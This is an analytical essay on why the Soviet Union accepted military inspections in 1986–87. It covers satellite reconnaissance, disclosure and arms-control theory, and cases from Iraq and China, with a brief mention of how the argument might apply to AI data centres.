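# The declining military value of secrecy in an age of satellite reconnaissance

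## The argument and its background

In August and September 1986 the Soviet Union agreed to admit foreign military inspectors to its territory, after decades of refusing them. In December 1987 it accepted far more extensive inspections in the INF Treaty, under which it and the United States scrapped all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. One explanation is that American satellites already revealed most of what Soviet secrecy was meant to hide, and the secrecy that remained led Western analysts to assume the worst. On this view, openness did Moscow little harm and could even help it. The argument may also apply to artificial intelligence, since satellites can photograph data centres, though not trained models or the methods behind them.

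The Soviet Union changed its position on military inspections abruptly. In January 1984 a conference of 35 states opened in Stockholm to negotiate ways of lowering the risk of war in Europe, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, dismissed Western demands for inspection as "an excuse to peek through the neighbor's fence". On 19 August 1986 the Soviet ambassador, Oleg Grinevsky, told the conference that his government could accept inspections and would refuse none until the year's quota was used up, according to *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections* in the Los Angeles Times. Ten days later Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the general staff, offered to fly foreign observers over Soviet manoeuvres in Soviet aircraft. Until then, the Soviet government had treated such flights as a pretext for spying on its northern naval bases, according to *Soviets Offer West Limited Flyovers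 of Maneuvers* in the same newspaper.

The Stockholm agreement followed in September. States had to announce any manoeuvre of 13,000 troops or 300 tanks 42 days ahead, and to admit observers to those of more than 17,000 troops. A state that suspected an unannounced concentration of forces could demand an inspection from the air, and the host had to supply an aircraft within 12 hours. No country had to accept more than three such inspections a year (*Europe Security Pact Approved*, Los Angeles Times). President Reagan, in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1986), called the agreement the first East-West accord in which Moscow had agreed to inspection of military activities on its territory.

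A year earlier, *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control* (Shearer, 1985), by a US Air Force colonel, had urged Washington to press for inspection but predicted that the Soviets would give ground grudgingly. The CIA official who forwarded the study to the agency's director in August 1985 described the Soviet Union as "neurotic about secrecy and deception". The Soviets had agreed to some inspection, but not of their armed forces. A 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions provided for American observers at Soviet blast sites, though the US Senate had not ratified it when Shearer wrote. In 1985 Moscow let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect some civil nuclear plants. An American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times's *Soviets OK Nuclear Plant Checks* welcomed the step but remarked that Moscow had picked the plants itself and offered the least sensitive ones.

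### What the Soviet military kept secret, and why

The Soviet armed forces kept far more secrets than most, and were still keeping them well after the reforms of the late 1980s had begun. Tsypkin (1990), in *Glasnost and Secrecy in the Soviet Military*, a study for the US Department of Defense, quotes the head of Soviet military censorship on what the press could not print in November 1989. His list included the location of units, troop organisation tables, aspects of combat readiness, and secret weapons. The general in charge of military maps opposed releasing any at a scale of 1:100,000 or larger, and defended keeping some eighteenth-century maps classified. Moscow published what it called its real defence budget only in 1989, and Tsypkin found that the figure appeared to omit whole categories of spending, such as military training for schoolboys before the draft. Weapons laboratories and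 test ranges stayed closed to foreigners until about then, and a law from the early 1980s forbade citizens to share unclassified professional information with foreigners.

Tsypkin dates the extreme form of Soviet secrecy to after 1936. He gives several reasons for it, but does not attribute it to communism as such or to an unbroken Russian tradition. German officers and engineers worked closely with the Red Army until 1933, and Western observers watched a major exercise near Kiev, including parachute landings, as late as 1936.

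One source of Soviet military secrecy was the purge of the late 1930s, in which tens of thousands of officers faced charges of spying for foreign powers. Their successors learned to protect themselves by disclosing nothing. Another source was the German attack of June 1941. Germany nearly defeated the Soviet Union by surprise with conventional weapons alone, and Soviet planners concluded that a surprise nuclear attack could decide a war at its outset. New conventional weapons might do so too, if the enemy did not know about them. Concealment was therefore a form of defence, and it also helped in attack. In 1945 the Soviets used a deception plan to hide the movement of large forces across the country before they struck the Japanese army in Manchuria, and they came to regard that campaign as their finest.

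After 1945 the Soviet Union also had weaknesses to hide. Stalin did not want the outside world to understand how badly the war had damaged the country, and his successors commanded forces that were used to being technologically behind. Secrecy also served the bureaucracy by covering up favouritism in promotions and the gap in living standards between the high command and ordinary officers. Nobody was in charge of the policy as a whole. Individual ministries decided what was secret, usually on the advice of their own lower levels, and mostly ignored the rules for declassifying old material, so secrecy could continue after the reasons for it had gone.

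Shearer stressed another benefit of secrecy to the Soviet Union. Soviet analysts could follow American forces through congressional hearings, Pentagon reports and trade journals such as *Aviation Week*, while American analysts faced a state that tightly controlled information. Accepting mutual inspection meant giving up this one-sided advantage, so Shearer thought the Soviet reluctance entirely understandable.

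### Four terms

The Cold War rivals had several ways to learn about each other's forces, and the argument depends on the differences between them.

*National technical means* are a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts, which it uses to watch another state without that state's help. The first strategic arms agreement, SALT I of 1972, relied on them entirely for verification. The United States had insisted on inspectors through most of the 1960s but dropped the demand once its satellites could count missile silos and submarines. Both sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Shearer points out that this method of verification shaped the agreement, which limited launchers, because satellites could count them, but not the number of warheads on each missile.

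In an *on-site inspection*, foreign inspectors visit a place on a state's territory to check what is there. American teams carried out 114 of these inspections in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia in July and August 1988, the first 60 days of inspections under the INF Treaty, according to an official history that the Federation of American Scientists hosts online. Other Americans took up permanent posts at the gates of a missile assembly plant at Votkinsk to check what came out.

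Those teams were checking a *declaration*, a state's own statement of what it has and where. The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) sets out how each side handed over the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of all the missiles and launchers covered by the INF Treaty when it was signed, and then had to update the figures every six months. A state that cannot inspect has to take the other side's declaration on trust, but inspection without a declaration is little better, since the inspectors have no claim to test.

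A *worst-case estimate* puts a rival's strength at or near the top of what the evidence allows. The Soviet SS-20, which the INF Treaty later abolished, carried three warheads and had a range of about 5,000 kilometres. Shearer observed that with two warheads, or with lighter ones, it could have struck targets in the United States, and that satellites had great difficulty distinguishing it from the longer-range SS-16. An analyst who counted every SS-20 as an intercontinental weapon would have produced a worst-case estimate that the satellite photographs could not disprove.

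### From Open Skies to the INF Treaty

In 1955, before any state had a satellite, the United States tried to get the Soviet Union to agree to aerial observation. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July, President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange blueprints of their military establishments and allow each other unlimited aerial photography. The plan became known as Open Skies. According to a later study, *Open Skies*, it was meant to test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament and to reduce the secrecy around Soviet military activities.

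Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, answered at the buffet that evening. The American note-taker recorded his answer as "100 percent negative" in the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955). Khrushchev said the flights would do nothing for disarmament or security and would only let the intelligence services of both countries confirm the fragmentary information they already had.

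In *Verification* (1990), a history of the Soviet position, the Soviet diplomats Kokeyev and Androsov explained why that confirmation mattered. They wrote that the United States could have used the photographs to aim its nuclear weapons more accurately at Soviet strategic sites. It had several times as many atomic weapons as the Soviet Union, and with accurate targeting it might have been able to destroy the Soviet forces in a first strike. A state with few weapons depends heavily on its enemy not knowing where they are. As members of the Soviet foreign ministry, Kokeyev and Androsov had some interest in making its past refusals look reasonable, but they did not defend all of them. They thought the old attitude to inspection became an anachronism once the two sides reached rough parity, around 1970.

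For thirty years after Geneva, the Soviet Union formally held that disarmament had to come before inspection. In 1959 Khrushchev proposed to the United Nations complete disarmament within four years, after which an international body would have free access everywhere. Western governments wanted inspection first, and would not disarm until they knew they could check compliance. Moscow saw inspection without disarmament as disguised intelligence gathering.

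Satellites provided a way around the dispute. Shearer recalls that in the early 1960s Soviet officials condemned them as tools of espionage and claimed a right to destroy them. Soviet opposition softened as the country's own satellites began to return pictures, and in SALT I the Soviet Union accepted the American ones. SALT II, which the two sides signed in 1979 but the US Senate never ratified, added exchanges of data and advance notice of some missile tests, though it still allowed no inspectors.

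In January 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet leader since the previous year, proposed a programme for abolishing nuclear weapons that included on-site inspection alongside national technical means. The Stockholm agreement followed in September. At the Reykjavik summit in October the Soviet side accepted intrusive inspection of intermediate-range missiles in principle, and on 8 December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed the INF Treaty. It provided for inspections during the three years of missile destruction and for ten years afterwards.

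### The five premises

Stated in full, the argument from satellites to inspectors has five premises:

1. American satellites saw most of what Soviet secrecy existed to hide.
2. Western analysts overestimated what stayed hidden.
3. The overestimates hurt the Soviet Union, because they fed Western arms programmes.
4. Soviet leaders came to believe all this.
5. The belief moved them to accept inspection.

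The first premise concerns what a government loses by being open. If Washington already knew from satellites where the missile bases were, a visit to one would reveal little. That alone is no reason to allow visits, and a cautious general staff might still refuse them. The second and third premises supply a reason. If a government hides a weak force, and its rival assumes the force is strong and arms against it, the government faces a greater threat with no more strength than before. It would then gain by showing what it had.

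Western writers had described this mechanism well before 1986. Shearer described an arms race in which each side plans against the worst it can imagine, because neither knows the other's intentions. The less a state knows about its rival, he wrote, the more it reacts to "possibility rather than reality", and the more it arms beyond the real threat. The rival sees a build-up that looks excessive and responds with its own.

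Unlike the first three premises, the last two are claims about what Soviet leaders thought and why they acted. They do not follow from the first three. Even if satellites could see nearly everything, Gorbachev could have opened the bases for some other reason, such as the state of the economy. He could also have believed mistakenly that secrecy had lost its value. The argument needs all five premises because it is meant to explain a decision.

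People in Moscow were already making at least parts of the argument during military glasnost, the policy of publishing more about the armed forces and admitting some foreign visitors. In September 1988 Vladimir Rubanov, a department head at a KGB research institute, criticised the Soviet "cult of secrecy" in the party journal *Kommunist*. According to Tsypkin's summary, he complained, among other things, that opponents of disarmament exploited the lack of information about the Soviet military to speed up the arms race. This is close to the second and third premises, although Rubanov blamed deliberate disinformation rather than the honest overestimates described in the argument.

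The first premise appears in Tsypkin's account of a quarrel over espionage. In May 1989 a writer in the defence ministry's newspaper, *Krasnaya Zvezda*, warned that American intelligence was taking advantage of glasnost. The writer argued that satellites could not judge the morale of troops or discover weapons still on the drawing board, so the Americans needed people on the ground, including treaty inspectors. Tsypkin read the article as an implicit reply to the idea that national technical means had "made secrecy itself obsolete". He found this idea in the "new thinking", the foreign policy doctrine of Gorbachev and his advisers, which put shared security above the confrontation of blocs. Writing in December 1990, he mentioned the idea in passing, without saying who held it or since when. His remark establishes that the argument was current in Moscow by the end of the decade, but not whether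 anyone in the leadership had it in mind in the summer of 1986.

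## When secrecy helps a state and when openness does

Military secrecy protects several things, and satellites threaten some of them much more than others. A state may want to hide the location of its targets, which was one reason the Soviet Union refused Open Skies in 1955. It may want to preserve technical surprise, since an enemy who does not know that a weapon exists, or how it works, cannot prepare a defence against it. It may be bluffing, as Khrushchev was about his missiles in the late 1950s, and need to stop others from counting its weapons. Or it may have real forces with serious gaps, such as empty ammunition stores, that it fears an enemy would exploit.

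A satellite photograph of a missile silo permanently reveals its location, because the silo cannot move. Photographs also expose bluffs about the number of large objects in the open. They do much less to prevent technical surprise, because satellites cannot photograph a weapon inside a laboratory, and they reveal almost nothing about low stocks, poor training or unreliable engines. Premise 1, that satellites revealed most of what Soviet secrecy existed to hide, is therefore plausible for the location and number of large weapons, but much less so for their quality or the condition of Soviet forces.

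It also matters whether a state is hiding a weapon's existence or only its capabilities. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) takes an example from the strategist Edward Luttwak. Soviet designers in the Cold War crowded missiles, guns and antennae onto the upper decks of their warships, while American designers put missiles in silos inside the hull. The American technology was far superior, but the Soviet ships looked more formidable. Anyone could count either navy's ships, but it was much harder to judge how well they would fight, so Luttwak described advanced weapons in peacetime as "black boxes".

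### What a rival can infer from silence

What should a state conclude when its rival discloses nothing about some part of its forces? The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom answered a commercial version of this question in separate papers in 1981. If a seller knows the quality of his goods and can prove it but offers no proof, a sensible buyer assumes that the goods are bad, since a seller with good ones would have proved it.

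The same reasoning applies to armed states. Suppose a state's threat level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the state knows its level but its rival does not. If the state reveals nothing, the rival at first assumes the average, 50. Every state below 50 then has a reason to prove its true level, because it looks more dangerous than it is. Once those states have done so, only states between 50 and 100 are still silent, so the rival takes silence to mean 75. This gives states between 50 and 75 a reason to come forward too. Once they do, the average of the silent states rises to 87.5, then to 93.75, and so on, until only the most threatening states stay silent and the rival takes silence to mean 100. Governments that understand this logic can skip the intermediate steps.

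Openness helps a state when it can prove its claims, disclosure does it no harm, and it wants to look less threatening. For much of the Cold War, the Soviet Union met none of these conditions. It could prove little without inspectors, and its unsupported statements were not very convincing. Disclosure would also have harmed it, especially in the 1950s, when it would have revealed targets. And Khrushchev wanted the country to look stronger than it was.

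By the mid-1980s, two of these obstacles were smaller. A state with rough nuclear parity has less need to bluff, and a state whose silos have already been photographed by satellites reveals little by confirming where they are. Openness still required proof, which inspectors could supply.

Even modest harm from disclosure stops the process early. Suppose that disclosure harms a state as much as looking 20 points more threatening would. If every state from 60 to 100 stays silent, the rival treats a silent state as an 80. A state at 60 would look 20 points less threatening if it disclosed, which would exactly offset the harm, so only states below 60 disclose. If the harm falls to 10 points, only states above 80 stay silent, and if it rises to 50, no state discloses. One way to understand the effect of satellites is that they made some secrets worthless and so reduced the harm from disclosing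 them, which can move a state from silence to openness even if its threat level has not changed.

The model complicates premise 2, that Western analysts overestimated what stayed hidden. When all three conditions hold, a rival who assumes the worst about a silent state is right. Overestimates arise only if the state is silent for some other reason and the rival fails to allow for it. The Soviet Union had many other reasons. It classified even eighteenth-century maps, so its refusal to discuss its missiles revealed very little about them. An analyst who took Soviet silence about a particular weapon as a sign of strength was treating a general habit of secrecy as evidence about that weapon.

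### The tension between premises 1 and 2

Premises 1 and 2 are in tension. If American satellites had seen everything, the United States would have overestimated nothing, and Moscow could not have improved its image by opening up. If the satellites had seen very little, the overestimates could have been enormous, but inspectors would also have had many real secrets to discover. The argument can work only if the two premises apply to different things.

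Suppose a state has 100 launchers, and its rival estimates from satellite images that there are between 95 and 105. The state also keeps missiles in storage buildings, where satellites cannot count them, and the rival's analysts guess that there are between 20 and 200. The rival plans for the worst case, so it assumes 105 launchers and 200 stored missiles.

| What the state proves | Rival's range | True number | Fall in the rival's upper figure |
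|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 95 to 105 | 100 | 5 |
| Stored missiles, if few | 20 to 200 | 50 | 150 |
| Stored missiles, if many | 20 to 200 | 190 | 10 |

Openness helps a state when its arsenal is much smaller than its rival thinks. It hardly helps to disclose launchers that the rival has already counted, or a large stockpile whose size the rival has guessed about right.

This creates a problem for the argument from satellites to inspectors. Showing the launchers is harmless but gains the state almost nothing. The state could gain a great deal by showing its stored missiles, but the rival would then learn something new, perhaps including where the missiles are. Premise 1 doesn't show that this is safe. The argument therefore also needs the claim that what the Soviet Union still hid was smaller than Western analysts feared and of little use as a secret.

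The gain from proving the number also depends on how the rival plans. A rival that used the middle of its range would assume 110 stored missiles. Proof that the true number was 50 would lower its figure by 60, but proof that it was 190 would raise it by 80, so a state with 190 would do better to keep the number secret. Proof can be damaging in itself unless the rival always plans for the worst. Even against such a rival, a state with 190 missiles would lower the figure by only 10, which might not justify letting inspectors in.

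### Enough access to verify, too much to be safe

A state may refuse inspectors even though it has no intention of cheating, because inspections reveal more than whether it is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns what else is there and how to attack the base. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses this problem to explain why states seldom agree to limit their weapons when an agreement would save both sides money. Fear that the other side will cheat is the usual explanation, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because a state can always remove that fear by allowing enough access.

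In their model one state might arm in secret, and the other has some chance of catching it. The first state keeps to an agreement as long as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. W is what the state expects from a conflict once it has the new weapons, V is what it gets if the other side catches and punishes it, λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and k is the programme's cost. The left-hand side is the reward the state risks losing. S is the value both sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and τ is the chance of detecting a programme that has not yet succeeded. δ, which is slightly below 1, discounts the future.

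The greater the temptation, the more often monitoring has to catch a secret programme. As an example with made-up numbers, let S = 10, λ = 0.1 and k = 1, and ignore the discount. Monitoring then has to catch a secret programme only about one time in nine if the new weapons would improve the state's position by 30, but two times in three if they would improve it by 80.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement and the maximum level of access the security requirement. Above the maximum, the monitoring state learns so much that it would do better to attack, or to build up its arms using what it has learned, than to keep the agreement. The other state foresees this and refuses. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible, however much both sides would save.

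The gap between the two limits depends on the weapon and on what else inspectors would see. Plants that make uranium or plutonium for bombs are few, large and slow, so inspectors can watch them without going near much else. Turning that material into a bomb takes little space and can pass for ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need access to many military bases. Secrecy in the rest of the country also makes inspection more dangerous for the government, because visitors can learn more of what it wants to hide, including corruption and dissent in the army.

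Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to restrict battleships in the Washington and London naval treaties without providing for inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the work. They never agreed to restrict armies or air forces. A factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so France insisted on inspection, and Britain refused it. The Admiralty admitted in 1932 that some British stocks had sunk to a dangerously low level, which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The government feared that if France learned of the shortages, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

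The British case complicates the lesson of the stored-missile example. Britain was weaker than others supposed, but it still had good reason to hide this because an ally would also find out. A state gains by correcting an overestimate only if those who hold it would respond in a way the state wants.

Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War arms agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself. A 1964 proposal to freeze the numbers of strategic weapons failed, while the similar SALT I talks succeeded a few years later, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to better satellites. The INF Treaty was different because it covered missiles that were smaller than those in fixed silos and sat on mobile launchers, which could move at night undetected by satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet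 Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth technology and industrial processes.

The negotiators broke the deadlock in the second round, when the United States reduced its request to access to a single missile factory. It proposed a sensor that could detect a banned missile leaving the factory without revealing the details of permitted ones. Memoirs and Politburo accounts suggest that Soviet political leaders had come to see the military's objections as a cover for waste and incompetence. On that view, inspection might embarrass the generals but would not change the balance of power.

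Satellites therefore make it less dangerous for a state to admit inspectors, since there is less left for them to discover, but they also make inspectors less necessary, as SALT I had shown. Moscow could have gone on refusing visits to anything that satellites could check. The INF Treaty needed inspections because satellites could not provide enough information to verify it.

The theory leaves out the benefit that premise 3 relies on, because Coe and Vaynman assume that inspection never gives the inspected state a military advantage. They explain in a footnote that a state would already have revealed any helpful information it could. This is Grossman and Milgrom's logic, and if it held for the Soviet Union, Moscow would have had no harmful overestimates left to correct by 1986. But a government cannot prove how many missiles are in a storage building just by announcing the number. Someone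 from the other side has to look. Inspection allowed Moscow to disclose facts of that kind, and it could have gained from doing so in a way that the model rules out.

Vaynman argues in her 2026 book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. The Soviet Union got a new leader in 1985, so this would be a rival explanation for the events of 1986, or at least an additional one.

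### When a state reveals its strengths

The Soviet argument concerns a state that shows it is weaker than its rival feared. States must also decide whether to show a strength to deter an enemy. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses weapons and sensors that may stop working once an enemy understands them. The title alludes to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but the machine deters nobody because the Soviets have not yet told anyone about it.

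Green and Long suggest that governments consider how unique a capability is and how easily the adversary could counter it. In their view, a government should conceal a capability that is irreplaceable and easy to counter, but can reveal one if it has alternatives and the adversary would be slow to react. Their later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, applies the same two considerations to long peacetime rivalries, in which the political gains from showing a capability may outweigh the military loss.

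Secrecy helped the US Navy track Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. The Navy kept quiet about this ability for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines harder to hear. DOSITS's *The Cold War*, a history of the American underwater listening network, records that the Soviets did quieten their submarines in response to secrets that John Walker, a naval communications specialist, sold to Moscow from 1968 until 1985. The United States took years to recover some of the tracking ability it had lost. According to East German intelligence, the United States also developed a method of interfering with Soviet military command systems in the early 1980s, under the name CANOPY WING. Soviet engineers could probably have fixed the weakness fairly easily had they known about it, so Washington had every reason to keep the method secret.

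By contrast, the United States chose openness in 1983. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove that Moscow was lying about the incident. The ability to intercept that traffic was useful but not unique. Green and Long add that the Soviet air defence forces were too rigid, and too powerful in the bureaucracy, to accept an expensive overhaul of their communications.

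A government can sometimes reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were real, while apparently feeding them false information about the technology. As late as 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could defeat stealth. Satellites are of little help against this kind of secrecy, because a photograph of an aircraft on a runway can show that it exists but not why radar fails to detect it.

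Premise 3 assumes that a rival's overestimates hurt the state that provokes them, but they may not. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, describes how a state may show part of a capability so that competitors spend money on defences against something they only half understand. The state benefits if the rival wastes its budget on defences, but not if the rival buys more weapons and aims them at the state. Premise 3 therefore depends on both whether Western governments overestimated and what they bought as a result.

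### Iraq before 2003

Iraq is a hard case for the view that weak states gain by showing their weakness. Saddam Hussein's government had no weapons of mass destruction, but the United States believed it was still pursuing them, and that belief contributed to an invasion that destroyed the government. Premises 2 and 3 held strongly for Iraq, yet Saddam still did not open up fully.

Charles Duelfer led the Iraq Survey Group, which investigated the weapons after the invasion. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of the group's 2004 report, found that Iraq had essentially lost its capability in 1991. Saddam meant, mainly because of Iran, to rebuild it once the United Nations lifted its sanctions. Until then, he tried to cooperate with inspectors enough to end the sanctions, while keeping his scientists' expertise intact and limiting foreign intrusion.

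Saddam had some reason to hide that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, apart from any wish to acquire them later. RFE/RL reported that Duelfer's team found a strategy of deliberate ambiguity, aimed mainly at deterring Iran. Many senior Iraqi officers did not know until late 2002 whether the country had such weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, Duelfer testified that Saddam credited chemical weapons with saving Iraq from defeat by Iran in the 1980s, and thought his chemical and biological weapons had deterred the United States from overthrowing him after the Gulf War.

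Saddam gave a similar explanation after his capture. FBI agents held 20 formal interviews and at least five informal conversations with him in 2004, according to the National Security Archive (2009), which obtained the records. In notes from June of that year, quoted by The Spokesman-Review, he called Iran the major factor in his refusal to let the inspectors return and said he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about what the United States would do.

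If this is right, the disclosure model fails for Iraq because it includes only one rival, while Saddam Hussein faced two. He wanted to look harmless to Washington and dangerous to Tehran, but he could not prove to Washington that he had no weapons of mass destruction without also proving it to Tehran.

Coe and Vaynman reject the Iranian explanation, citing research in captured Iraqi records that found no evidence for it and a good deal against it. They argue that Saddam obstructed inspectors to stay alive. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow throughout the period. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors needed to search the presidential palaces, which were big enough to hide a weapons programme, but Saddam lived in them. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, which was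 responsible for concealing weapons programmes but also guarded Saddam. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

The tapes are better evidence than the interviews because Saddam was not speaking to his captors when he made them. But they do not rule out a second motive, since a ruler can fear both assassins at home and an army across the border. Either way, disclosure was harmful to him, and the Americans did not understand how harmful. In 2002 their intelligence agencies judged, almost entirely by presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing the weapons. Iraq was so good at concealment that the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them. Senior officials treated its resistance to full inspection as a sign that it had something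 to hide. They were reasoning like Grossman and Milgrom's buyer, and they would have been right if Saddam had had nothing to lose from disclosure. Inspectors did return in late 2002, but the United States invaded the following March.

### China's silo fields

Unlike Iraq, which hid something satellites could not see, China stayed secretive even after satellites exposed what it had been hiding. In the summer of 2021, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the Federation of American Scientists and the US Air Force's Air University used commercial satellite images to identify three fields of missile silos under construction in the deserts of northern China. The fields had room for roughly 300 missiles or more, while China had operated only about 20 silos for intercontinental missiles for decades. Beijing had not announced the silos, did not explain them afterwards,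 and has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal.

American estimates rose sharply. In 2020 the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military had put the stockpile of warheads in the low 200s and expected it to at least double within a decade. The report of November 2021, a few months after the discoveries, forecast at least 1,000 by 2030. The December 2025 report put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and still forecast more than 1,000 by 2030. The Federation of American Scientists and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated about 600 for early 2025. Their agreement with the Pentagon is limited confirmation, because outside researchers also draw on the Pentagon's reports.

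The images show how many silos there are and where, but not how many contain missiles, how many warheads each missile carries, or whether the warheads are on the missiles or in storage. The Pentagon judged in 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the new silos, which leaves about 200 in doubt. An almost perfect count of the silos is therefore compatible with 100 warheads, if 100 silos hold missiles with one warhead each, and with 900, if 300 hold missiles with three each.

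Uncertainty about what the silos contain may be useful to China. Some of the researchers suggested in 2021 that China might move a few missiles among many silos, so that an attacker would have to waste warheads on empty ones. Secrecy would then still protect the missiles, even though anyone can buy a picture of the silos. Holmes sees similar advantages for China at sea. Its newer destroyers resemble American ships with the Aegis air defence system, and Chinese specialists sometimes call them "China Aegis", but outsiders cannot tell whether they perform as well. Beijing gets the political benefit of an impressive fleet without releasing the technical details.

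None of this shows whether China's hidden forces are larger or smaller than the estimates. A government might keep quiet because it has more warheads than the Pentagon thinks and wants to avoid alarm, or because it has fewer and wants its rivals to believe the larger number. The disclosure model predicts openness only from a state that wants to look less threatening, and China may not want that.

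## What American satellites saw and missed

In 1955, when the Soviet Union turned down Open Skies, the United States had very few photographs of the Soviet interior. The U-2, a spy plane that flew above the reach of Soviet fighters, began to supply them in July 1956. U-2s made about two dozen flights over the country, each covering only the land near its route, before a Soviet missile shot one of the planes down on 1 May 1960 and Eisenhower stopped the flights. By then the CIA and the US Air Force were testing a photographic satellite, Corona, which they passed off as a scientific programme called Discoverer. The first 13 missions returned no usable pictures, according to the CIA's *About CORONA*.

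The fourteenth mission, on 18 August 1960, photographed 4.3 million square kilometres of Soviet territory, about a fifth of the country, and used more film than all the U-2 flights up to then. These figures come from *CORONA*, a history by the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that ran the American spy satellites. The satellite dropped its film in a capsule, which an aircraft caught over the Pacific as it came down by parachute.

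A second series of satellites, Gambit, began work in 1963. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, which draws on declassified documents, Corona searched large areas for new installations, and Gambit then photographed a few of them closely enough for analysts to estimate a missile's range or a bomber's load. Hexagon, which replaced Corona, searched large areas in almost as much detail as the early Gambits. It photographed a strip 670 kilometres wide, according to the National Reconnaissance Office's *Historical Summary of the HEXAGON Program* (1986).

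Early American reconnaissance satellites used film, so their pictures arrived late. In August 1968, Corona photographs of Soviet forces massing to invade Czechoslovakia reached analysts only after the invasion. The KH-11, which first flew on 19 December 1976, sent its images to the ground through a relay satellite and cut the delay from days to minutes, according to The Space Review. In a 1976 overview, the National Reconnaissance Office expected it to help with warning and crisis monitoring.

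| System | In use | Resolution | Coverage | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 | 1956–60 (over the Soviet Union) | Similar to early Gambit | Land near each route | Days |
| Corona | 1960–72 | 12 m, later about 2 m | 4.3 million sq km on the first successful mission | Days |
| Gambit | 1963–84 | About 60 cm at first | Selected targets | Up to several weeks |
| Hexagon | 1971–84 | 74 cm, later 38 cm | 28 to 100 million sq km per mission, free of cloud | A week to over two months |
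| KH-11 | From 1976 | Still secret | Still secret | Minutes |

Resolution is roughly the smallest distance at which an analyst can tell two objects apart. At a resolution of 12 metres, an analyst could find an airfield but not identify the aircraft on it. The best Hexagon mission photographed an area more than four times the size of the Soviet Union, although some of its pictures were of other countries.

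Cloud obscured much of what Hexagon photographed. *100 Miles Up* (Deutsch 2024) puts the total area photographed at 877 million square miles. Slightly less than half of that was free of cloud, if the National Reconnaissance Office counted area in the same way. Long missions also delayed the film. Hexagon carried four main capsules and its longest mission lasted 270 days, so the capsules on that mission came back more than two months apart on average.

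The United States also had periods with no film satellite in orbit. The last successful Hexagon mission ended in October 1984, two months after the last Gambit, and the next Hexagon exploded at launch on 18 April 1986. When the Soviet Union agreed at Stockholm that summer to accept inspections, the United States depended on the KH-11 for new photographs. The gap did not make old secrets valuable again, because analysts already had more than twenty years of photographs of fixed bases.

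### How analysts counted weapons

Missile silos were the easiest strategic weapons to count. Each took many months to build, so a satellite that missed one on its first pass had plenty of other chances. If cloud hid a site on half of all attempts to photograph it, four attempts during construction would all fail one time in 16, and ten would all fail less than one time in a thousand. By 1968, American analysts were willing to state flatly that no new intercontinental missile complexes had appeared in the Soviet Union in the past year. They reasoned that Corona would have photographed any that existed.

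Soviet shipyards assembled submarines under cover but had to put them in the water before they were finished. Analysts could then count the hulls at the yards and later at the bases. Heavy bombers needed long runways and stood in the open.

A missile test was over in minutes, so cameras were of little use and the United States relied on other sensors. Ground stations around the Soviet border picked up telemetry, the radio signals that a missile sends to its designers during a test flight. One of the most important was at Diyarbakir in Turkey. Pesavento (2012) uses declassified CIA summaries to document its role in following Soviet space launches. Ships and aircraft waited under the path of the falling warheads. From 1970, a satellite called Rhyolite also intercepted telemetry.

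The National Reconnaissance Office claims that, after Corona had disproved the "missile gap" of the early 1960s, photographs and intercepted signals gave consistently accurate counts of Soviet missiles, bombers and submarines. The agency is judging its own work, but a memorandum that accompanied SALT II offers some outside support. In it, both governments agreed that on 1 November 1978 the Soviet Union had 1,398 launchers for intercontinental missiles, 950 missile launchers on submarines and 156 heavy bombers. American negotiators are unlikely to have accepted those figures if their own count had been very different.

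### SALT I without inspectors

SALT I consisted of two agreements signed in May 1972. The Interim Agreement limited launchers for long-range missiles on land and on submarines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side only two sites for shooting down the other's missiles. A new silo field or a third defensive site would have been a large building project in the open, which Hexagon would probably have found.

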